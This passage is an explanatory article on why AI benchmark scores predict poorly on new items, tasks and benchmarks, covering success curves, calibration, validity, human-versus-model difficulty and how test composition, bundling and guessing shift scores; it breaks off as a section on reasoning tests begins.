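# Why AI test results fail to predict performance on new tasks

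## What it takes to turn a test score into a prediction

An AI benchmark tests AI systems with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers commonly use them to predict how the model will do on untested tasks. These predictions often fail, partly because of the models, partly because of the tests, and partly because a single score contains very little information.

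In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. According to the company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. This score isn't enough to predict whether R1 will solve a particular AIME problem, because a model could score about 80% either by always solving four-fifths of the problems and never the rest, or by solving every problem four times out of five. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use the same score as an example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They argue that nobody can use it to make an informed estimate for a single problem, even knowing that one problem is very easy and another very hard. They add that the average extrapolates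 poorly to other mathematics benchmarks.

DeepSeek's own figures give more support to using AIME scores to predict results on other mathematics contests. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, one point away from its AIME score. DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also stayed within four points of their AIME results. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly below Sonnet (36.2% against 38.9%), even though it had more than doubled Sonnet's score on AIME (39.2% against 16.0%). A reader with only the AIME scores could not have known that they would carry over to CNMO but not to LiveCodeBench.

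### What an average measures

An *item* is one question or problem in a test; some researchers call it an instance. A *task* is a set of items of one kind, such as date arithmetic, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items, from one or more tasks, with a scoring rule. For example, Zhou and colleagues assembled 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 493 items in the date-arithmetic task. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, adds to the definition that a community of researchers has adopted the benchmark as a shared way to compare methods.

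*Average accuracy* is the share of test items a model solves. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats it as an estimate of the model's average performance over all the items that could have come from the same source. This estimate is justified if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. More items make the estimate more precise. A score near 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 30 items, but only about a third of a point on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge.

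Even when all three conditions hold, they only support a claim about the model's average performance on more items of the same kind. Averages are easier to predict than single results because errors on single items partly cancel. *BenchPress*, a method described in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to estimate its scores on the others, with a median error of 3.93 points. Those estimates are useful to someone who wants to skip expensive tests, but much less useful to an employer who needs to know whether the model will check one particular contract correctly.

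A prediction also gets harder as the new case moves away from the evaluator's data, and it can move in several directions:

| What is new | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Only the items | The model's answers to 400 date-arithmetic questions | Whether it will solve the next one |
| The task | Its answers on date arithmetic and similar tasks | Whether it can put events in order |
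| The benchmark | Its answers on benchmarks in law and chemistry | How it will do on olympiad mathematics |
| The model | Other models' answers to the same items | How next month's model will do |
| The conditions of use | Its answers to self-contained test questions | How it will do inside a firm |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) calls prediction on familiar tasks interpolation and prediction on unseen tasks extrapolation. The bottom row of the table is the hardest to study with test data alone. Most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

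### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers call such new cases "out of distribution", a phrase with two easily confused meanings. In machine learning, it usually refers to inputs unlike the AI system's training data. In work on evaluation, it often refers to cases unlike the test data an evaluator used to build a prediction. A case can be new in one sense but not the other. For example, a model's training data may include thousands of date-arithmetic problems even if the evaluator has never used a date-arithmetic test.

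The evaluator's sense of "out of distribution" is the relevant one for forecasting from test scores. Outsiders can also check it, since evaluators know which results they used in their predictions but can seldom find out what a language model was trained on. The training sense still matters because it helps explain why predictions fail. If a model was trained on plenty of material like the test and little like the new task, its success rate on the test will be too high for the new task. Predictions can also fail out of distribution because of a different mix of items, a new kind of model or new conditions of use.

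### The success curve

To predict single items, an evaluator needs some quantity that varies from item to item, and the obvious candidate is difficulty. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has a standard formula that links difficulty to the chance of success. Krumdick and colleagues apply it to language models:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the item. *Ability* is a number for the model and *difficulty* is a number for the item, both on the same scale. Discrimination, a, sets how sharply p falls as items get harder. The exponential function is written exp. The model's *success curve* is the plot of p against difficulty.

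If a model has an ability of 3 and a is 1, the exponent for an item of difficulty 1 is −2, which makes p 88%. At difficulty 3, ability and difficulty cancel and p is 50%. At difficulty 5, p is 12%. If a is 2 instead, the three values become 98%, 50% and 2%, so the model almost always succeeds on the easiest item and almost always fails on the hardest. If a is close to zero, all three values are near 50%, and knowing an item's difficulty barely helps predict the result.

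On this definition, ability is the difficulty at which the success curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 should therefore solve about half of the items at difficulty 4. Zhou and colleagues warn against the natural assumption that it should solve most of them. The curve also shows why an average score depends on both the model and the test. When a = 1, the model above would average 50% on a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of item, and 88% on a test made only of the easiest kind.

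The formula's predictions depend on accurate estimates of ability and difficulty. Evaluators can fit both from many models' answers to the same items, or they can rate what each item demands against a written rubric. Fitting can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted, which is a problem when the goal is to predict performance on new items. A single ability score may also be too crude for a model that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry, so Krumdick and colleagues extend the formula to give each model several abilities and each item a set of weights on them.

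### Scoring the predictions

Any method that assigns each item a probability of success must itself be tested, and two measures are standard. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins of equal width, compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of items the model solved, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

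Suppose a model solves 798 of the 1,000 items on a test, and a predictor gives every item a 79.8% chance of being solved. All the predictions fall in one bin, where they match the model's actual success rate, so the calibration error is zero. But every success is tied with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the predictions give no indication of which items the model will solve. On a second test, where the model solves only 60% of the items, the same predictor has a calibration error of 0.198 and its AUROC is still 0.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude more generally that average accuracy, used as a predictor, cannot distinguish between items and is well calibrated only in distribution.

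A predictor can also rank items correctly but give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model solves four items out of five, and a predictor gives 35% to each of the four and 15% to the fifth. The predictor's AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 0.55. Someone choosing which jobs to give the model could use this ordering as it stands, but the percentages would badly mislead anyone budgeting for mistakes.

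These measures show the difference between new tasks and new benchmarks. As a baseline for their own method, Zhou and colleagues built a predictor that used only a numerical summary of the words in each question. Its AUROC, averaged over 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones, was 0.81 on familiar tasks, 0.74 on new tasks and 0.48 on new benchmarks, which is slightly worse than chance. Anyone who had tested it only on familiar tasks would have thought its predictions were fairly good.

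### Measuring an ability and predicting a result

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. *Predictive validity* is how well results on the test predict results on other tasks. Krumdick and colleagues use MMLU to explain why predictive validity often depends on construct validity. People who run MMLU rarely care about the multiple-choice questions themselves. They assume that answering the questions takes some general abilities, and that a model's score helps predict its performance on other tasks that need the same abilities.

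Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, and that each further use of the score needs its own support. To extend a result from one benchmark to others, a researcher needs evidence that performance holds up across related problems. To extend it to a whole activity, such as image classification, the researcher must also argue that the benchmark captures the essentials of that activity. A decision based on the score must meet further conditions, including fairness across the people it affects.

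One way to check construct validity is to compare how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is a method for auditing benchmarks question by question.

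A test can fail such a check and still predict well. Krumdick and colleagues note that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so a "reasoning" test that mostly rewards knowledge may still predict other scores adequately. The mislabelling becomes a problem when a new task requires reasoning but not the knowledge, or when a new kind of model is much better at one than the other.

### Rankings travel better than scores

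How much of this matters depends on who is using the score. Developers use benchmarks to compare models at release, so they only need to know which model is better. Regulators need to know how well a model performs in absolute terms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness requirements on high-risk systems, and for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Employers need success rates on their own work. Forecasters need trends that hold for future models. Lee attributes much of the recent impression that AI progress is accelerating to one chart from METR, a Berkeley research group.

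Benchmarks serve developers best, if the computer scientist Moritz Hardt is right. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks and argues that they replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies do not.

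His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification that was central to the field in the 2010s. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. The success curve suggests why this might happen. When a is 1, models of ability 3 and 4 solve 50% and 73% of items at difficulty 3. At difficulty 5 they solve only 12% and 27%, but the model with higher ability still scores higher.

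That reasoning assumes that there is a single ability and that no model has had special practice. Hardt himself doubts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models. Their training data differ in unknown ways, so a worse model may score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile. Adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order at the top. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving human tests to AI systems, goes further and argues that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. The format of the questions may matter too. When *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation project, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but 0.25 on four where the form of the answer affected the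 scoring. These figures are rough because the comparison covered only three models.

Rankings of language models do sometimes carry over from tests to real cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can forecast the effects of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes and found a correlation of 0.92. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92 and leaves out the uncertainty in the benchmark scores. In 89% of pairs, the model that scored higher on the benchmark was also the better forecaster of real changes. This is good evidence for choosing between two models, but an employer deciding whether to use either of them still needs the success rate, since the better model in the example above fails almost three-quarters of the time at difficulty 5.

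## Why tasks that look easy to people can be hard for models

People usually judge how hard a task is by the effort it would take them. Teachers assign questions to a school grade, experts mark them as easy, medium or hard, researchers count the steps in a solution, and forecasters use the time a person would need. These judgements predict other people's results fairly well, because people tend to learn skills in a similar order. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add two fractions. A language model learns about both from the same text, in no such order, so it may solve the calculus problem and still fail to add the fractions.

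*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about places, science questions and text transformations. The researchers used a simple measure of difficulty for each kind of item, such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram, and ran a survey to relate these measures to how hard people found the items. The models succeeded more often on items that people found easier, but they made errors at even the lowest levels of difficulty. Newer models left fewer questions unanswered than older ones but more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers often overlooked the mistakes.

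Those models are now several generations old, and the finding about easy items needs some revision. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that several leading models of January 2025 made no errors on hundreds of very simple arithmetic questions, though they still made errors on other easy questions. The finding that difficulty differs between people and models has held up better, and researchers have since measured this mismatch with far more models.

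### How closely the two kinds of difficulty agree

Comparing difficulty for people and models requires a measure for models that doesn't depend on human opinion. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated this difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six benchmarks, which cover school science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the success-curve formula with discrimination fixed at 1, so an item counts as hard if few models solve it, after allowing for how able those models are. They then tested newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest, which suggests that the order of difficulty is similar enough across models to be useful.

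That order has little to do with the human one. Kordi and colleagues compared the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most of the correlations were close to zero. These are the two highest and some of the lowest:

| Benchmark | Human measure of difficulty | Correlation with model difficulty |
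|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

Problems with more steps are harder for models on GSM8K, but this pattern does not hold on MATH, even though both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. On ARC, a school-science benchmark, expert ratings of difficulty correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for models.

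The same researchers also tested whether models that learn hard material can then handle easier material, as people usually can. They trained seven models on one tenth of a benchmark's items at a time, grouped by difficulty, and tested them on the other nine tenths. Training helped most on items of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes it made a model worse at items much easier or harder than those it had trained on. So even when difficulty is measured from models' own results, success at one level is only limited evidence of success at much easier levels.

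Answer length and reasoning steps are only stand-ins for human difficulty. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured it more directly, using results from 10,000 people for each of 58 daily New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles. Players form as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. Tuck and Verma gave the same puzzles to Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations that varied in model size and how much the models could reason before answering. For each word, they compared the share of people who missed it with how often a model missed it. The correlation ranged from 0.28 for some of the Qwen3 models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

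If difficulty for people and difficulty for the model both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that in about 59% of random word pairs, the word that is harder for people is also harder for the model, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.42, the figure is 64%.

One of the extreme disagreements was over the word "data", which about 91% of people found but the models missed in 94% of their attempts. The miss rate is high partly because 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, the best of which found only 23% of all the words. But the stronger models also did badly on this word. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the models made 195 attempts, and about 12 succeeded. Even if all 12 successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, those two models missed the word in about 33 of their 45 attempts. The human figure may be somewhat inflated, because the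 puzzle's website offers hints.

What is hard for people seems to match what is hard for models more closely across whole tasks than across single items. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 task-language pairs, such as judging sentiment in Arabic. Models tended to score well where people did, with a correlation of 0.52. With only 19 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The human scores came from three of the paper's own authors, and some of the answer keys were doubtful. On one task, naming the emotion in a short text, the annotators agreed only 52% of the time. A bad key can lower human and model scores together, so part of the correlation may come from bad keys rather than from shared difficulty.

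Asking models which tasks are hard doesn't help much. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had language models rate 60 graduate-level economics problems for difficulty and, separately, solve them. Good ratings would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but the correlation was only −0.185. The ratings identified the problems the models did worst on but were of little use for the rest. The models solved 38% of the problems in the quarter they rated hardest and about 67% in each of the two quarters they rated easiest.

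Human difficulty therefore helps predict model difficulty, but only weakly for individual items. The success curve is usually much flatter when a model's results are plotted against human difficulty than against difficulty for models. An evaluator who relies on human judgement will expect too much of the model on items people find easy and too little on items they find hard.

### What might cause the mismatch

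One explanation is that models do well on whatever is common in their training data, which may not be what people find easy. Results across languages give this some support. El Assadi and colleagues also compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. People never beat the best model on an English task, but they did clearly better at judging sentiment in Arabic (95.0 against 77.5) and whether Arabic sentences mean the same thing (67.5 against 40.9). El Assadi and colleagues point to the dominance of English in training data and to cultural knowledge that the models lack. However, Arabic has the same top rating as English on the scale of language resources they cite, while Danish has a lower rating and the best models beat people on both Danish tasks. This pattern is too irregular, and the samples too small (one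 annotator and at most 50 items for each non-English task), to show that the amount of text explains the gap.

The word puzzles count against the simplest version of this explanation, since "data" and "papa" are common words in any large collection of text. Tuck and Verma suggest that a word's spelling matters more than its frequency. Many of the words that people found and models missed have doubled or repeated letters, such as "illicit", "annotation" and "nana". In a sentence, the context makes such a word likely, but a puzzle provides only the letters, and the model may assign a low probability to an unusual sequence of them. Tuck and Verma haven't tested this hypothesis.

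Wording is easier to test because researchers can change it without changing the underlying problem. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 35 models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions to estimate what makes a question hard for models. They then trained another model to rewrite questions to make them harder, and singled out the rewrites that changed only the phrasing, the numbers or some irrelevant detail. These rewrites lowered accuracy from 80% to 69% on questions that models had found easy, and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. Li and colleagues argue that the required reasoning stayed the same, so the surface changes must have caused the drop.

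This is fairly good evidence that models react to features that people would ignore, but Li and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would find the rewrites no harder. They also rewarded the rewriting model for producing harder questions, so the results indicate how much a well-chosen change of wording can lower performance. An ordinary paraphrase may lower it much less.

Another common explanation is that language models don't receive text letter by letter. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model works with a number for each. This could explain why models that wrote fluent essays once miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Tuck and Verma checked whether it also explains their results. The models found long words much less often than short ones, and long words tend to have more tokens. But among the Qwen3 models, which all split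 text the same way, the number of tokens didn't help predict misses after the researchers controlled for the number of letters (the remaining correlation was −0.004).

Another result from the puzzles supports this. In all 39 configurations, no model listed a word containing a letter from outside the puzzle's seven. The models could evidently tell which letters a word contains, at least well enough to obey this rule, and mainly failed by not coming up with the words. Tokens may still be a handicap, because if they make every word equally harder to handle, comparing words can't reveal it.

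Models may fail easy questions about pictures because they perceive the pictures poorly. Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from VQA v2.0, a benchmark of simple questions about photographs, and tested models on the remaining 248. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17 of them wrong (6.9%), but only 3 of 274 grade-school mathematics problems (1.1%). GPT-4o's November version did about equally well on both, with 6 and 7 errors. Weak perception may therefore be a problem for some models and not for others, but the error counts can't show whether a model failed to see something in the photograph or saw it and drew the wrong conclusion.

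Long tasks raise a different problem, because the model has to pick out what matters from a growing record of its own work. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon, a video game that many children finish. Once the record of the game had grown well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans, although the model could accept about a million tokens. This was not a controlled experiment, and small errors also add up over thousands of moves, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the length of the record alone.

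Irrelevant text can lower accuracy in much shorter contexts too. In Akimitsu's main experiment, 38 models solved each economics problem with and without an added passage that had no bearing on the answer. The problems were typically 226 words long and the passages 37. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference small enough to be chance. Since both versions of a problem have the same solution, the added passage must have caused the drop. The experiment shows that models are easy to distract, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether they are easier to distract than people.

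The last explanation dates from the 1980s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that it is easier to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's perception and movement. People master such basic skills so early that they seldom describe them, which leaves little for a model to learn from text. In one item from the Winograd benchmark, a test of common sense, someone who has no spoon stirs their coffee with a pen. This turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". People can easily tell that "it" is the coffee, but most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested got this wrong, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

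This error fits Moravec's argument, but it fits the argument from frequency just as well, because in ordinary writing the thing full of ink is usually a pen. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need matched questions, some where the common phrasing suggests the right answer and some where it suggests the wrong one. If models did badly only on the second group, a lack of common sense would be the weaker explanation.

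### Guessing from one success to the next

The mismatch matters most when people decide what to use a model for. They can try only a few questions and have to guess from the answers how the model will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guess the *human generalization function*. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

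They collected 18,972 examples of such guesses from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, participants usually saw no connection and revised nothing, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind. The revisions were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

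A more capable model can make more mistakes in use when people make reasonable but wrong guesses about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who try the first model soon learn its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. When they see the second model solve multivariable calculus problems, they assume it can do all of mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, it gets a third of them wrong.

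Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, some way of choosing the questions makes the better model look worse, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show that real people choose questions that way.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' results, using BERT to estimate those expectations instead of asking people. For a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to succeed, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). For a cautious user who requires 99% confidence, Alpaca scored best (0.392) and GPT-4 worst (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

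The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The two figures imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61%. That one-point gap, calculated from 500 pairs of questions and estimated beliefs, could easily be due to chance. The more robust result is that people would give both models a better than even chance of success on the questions they fail.

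In one of the paper's examples, people who saw a model get an economics calculation right became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 got the economics right but the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of one football player through a series of position swaps but lost track of another in an almost identical question. The models and people's beliefs about them date from 2024 or earlier, and people may have learned to expect such lapses since then.

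### Errors on the simplest questions

People are least likely to check answers to questions that look easy, so a model's error rate on such questions matters even when it is low. Older benchmarks seem well suited to measuring it. Leading models score about 95% on GSM8K, and the usual explanation for the remaining 5% was faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested this explanation by cleaning samples from 15 older benchmarks. They call the cleaned samples *platinum benchmarks*. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, including 26 of the 300 in the GSM8K sample. The method can't catch a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

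Faulty questions explained only some of the errors. On GSM8K, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes were real. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, but only 10% on the Winograd questions.

The most reliable model was OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, with an average error rate of 0.75% across the text benchmarks. It made 2 errors on the cleaned GSM8K and 5 on the 195 Winograd questions. On the three simplest arithmetic benchmarks, it answered all 421 questions correctly. These results are a clear improvement on those of the models in the *Nature* study, but a model with a true error rate of up to about 0.7% could still plausibly answer all 421 questions correctly.

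Some of the remaining errors were specific to certain models. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events had happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A general difficulty scale based on people or on thousands of models would not have singled out these questions, because only a few models had difficulty with them.

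All these counts describe models from January 2025 or earlier. Akimitsu's results, published in August 2026, include newer models such as Qwen3.7 Max. The irrelevant passages lowered models' scores by 17.6 points on the problems they had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference is an artefact, since a model can't lose marks on a problem it never solves, and the trend weakens when Akimitsu leaves such cases out. But the newer models clearly still failed on problems they had rated easy. These are graduate-level problems, so the results don't show whether 2026 models would complete the platinum benchmarks without a mistake. Even a perfect score there would leave some doubt, because a model would have to answer about 3,000 clean questions without an error to show that it fails less than once in a thousand.

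## How the mix of tasks in a benchmark shapes its score

Even with a perfect measure of how hard each item is for models, an evaluator would still need to know how many easy and hard items a test contains. The average score depends on the model's success rate at each level of difficulty and on the share of items at that level:

S = Σ q(d) p(d)

Here S is the average score, q(d) is the share of items at difficulty d, p(d) is the model's success rate on those items, and Σ stands for the sum over all levels. The average is therefore the success curve weighted by the test's mix of difficulties. Here is one model on two tests:

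| Difficulty | Model's success rate | Share of items, first test | Share of items, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Average score** | | **76%** | **42%** |

On the first test, easy items contribute 57 points to the average, medium items 18 and hard items 1. On the second, they contribute 19, 18 and 5. The model's accuracy at each difficulty level is the same on both tests, so the 34-point difference comes entirely from the mix of easy, medium and hard items.

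Zhou and colleagues make the same point with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which solved 62% of 3,785 items that mainly required knowledge of natural science. They calculate that its score would fall below 40% if the 699 hardest items appeared 500 times each. The model's ability on their scale would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

### Correcting for a different mix

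An evaluator who knows the success rate at each level can forecast the score on a new mix by putting the new shares into the formula. For example, an employer whose work has the same mix as the second test could use the success rates from the first test to forecast a score of 42%.

The average alone isn't enough to make this forecast. A second model that solves 80% of easy items, 80% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones would also score 76% on the first test, but only 60% on the second. The forecast is also less certain when it relies heavily on items that were rare in the first test. If that test had 100 items, only ten would be hard, and the 42% forecast would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the original average.

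Reweighting works only if the items at each level are of the same kind in the test and the new task, so it fails when the new task makes demands that the test never sampled. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, gives an example from AIME. Students take this exam without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Good results on AIME therefore don't predict how a model will do on similar problems with larger numbers, which language models handle less well. Giving some AIME problems more weight can't fix this, because none of them test arithmetic with larger numbers.

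### Bundling and guessing

The format of a test can also raise or lower a score without any change in the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a test can bundle several simple steps into one item and give credit only if all are right. Zhou and colleagues use the example of ten simple additions marked as a single exercise. If a model gets each addition right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). The 82% understates how well the model can add, but it is the right figure for someone who needs all ten sums to be correct. If the errors tend to fall in the same exercises, the score will be between 82% and 98%.

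The effect of small errors at each step grows quickly with the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve about 88% of puzzles with seven discs (127 moves) but only 36% with ten (1,023 moves).

Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle and three others in the widely shared paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They found that models that reason at length did well up to a certain puzzle size, beyond which their accuracy collapsed, and concluded that these models could not really reason about the puzzles. Zhou and colleagues argue that larger puzzles mainly require more steps, and that the reasoning at each step is hardly more difficult. Their explanation fits the arithmetic above, but it rests on ratings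 of the puzzles, not a new experiment. It also assumes that following a long procedure without losing track isn't part of reasoning, which Shojaee and colleagues might dispute.

Multiple-choice questions usually raise scores because models can guess correctly. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. It would guess a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly on average, for a score of 55%. With ten options, it would score 46%. If it could always rule out two of the four options, it would score 70%. An evaluator can subtract the expected lucky guesses, but only after estimating how often the model can eliminate wrong options.

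Guessing also narrows the gap between a model's scores on different tests, because it adds more points on tests where the model knows fewer answers. If all the items in the two tests above had four options and the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its scores would rise from 76% to 82% and from 42% to 56.5%. The gap would shrink from 34 points to 25.5.

### What 20 benchmarks require

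An evaluator has to look at the items in existing tests to find out what the tests measure. Zhou and colleagues did this for their 20 benchmarks in the version of their study that *Nature* published in April 2026. They had a language model rate each item on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, using written rubrics that run from 0 to 5 and above. An item's *demand level* is its rating on one of these scales. They call the collection of rated items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

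They then compared the ratings with what the creators of each benchmark say it measures. A good test of an ability should include items at a wide range of levels, which they define as an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It should also demand little of anything else, with an average below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. By the study's figures, only five had a wide enough range on even one of the abilities they were supposed to measure. The table shows four that did not:

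| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Demands that vary widely | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences | 73.5% |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge | 71.2% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge | 89.0% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding details in the text | 88.0% |

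The civil service questions require considerable competence on almost every scale, with spatial reasoning and verbal expression the main exceptions. A model that gets a question wrong may have made a logical mistake or lacked a fact.

The questions in several tests of temporal reasoning vary too little in how much reasoning they require. TimeDial's questions are all easy, and GPT-4o scored 98.8% on them. That score is good evidence of how the model would do on other easy questions, but it doesn't show at what difficulty the model would start to fail. In TempReason and TimeQA, the questions differ more in the knowledge they require than in the reasoning. For example, one question in the ADeLe collection asks which position the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. The accompanying passage gives dates only for his later posts in the European Commission, so a model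 needs outside knowledge to put his Estonian posts in order.

These verdicts depend on some debatable choices. The cut-offs are conventions, and a test with only very hard items can fail the first criterion but still be useful for comparing strong models. ADeLe also has no scale for temporal reasoning, so the researchers counted it as quantitative and logical reasoning. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the temporal tests vary little in logical difficulty, but weaker evidence that they vary little in temporal difficulty. This objection applies less to MedCalcBench and the civil service questions, because the abilities they are meant to measure match the scales more closely.

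### Conflicting claims about reasoning

Differences in demands can explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models reason. Zhou and colleagues compared four tests that people use as evidence of reasoning. The scores below all belong to DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1:

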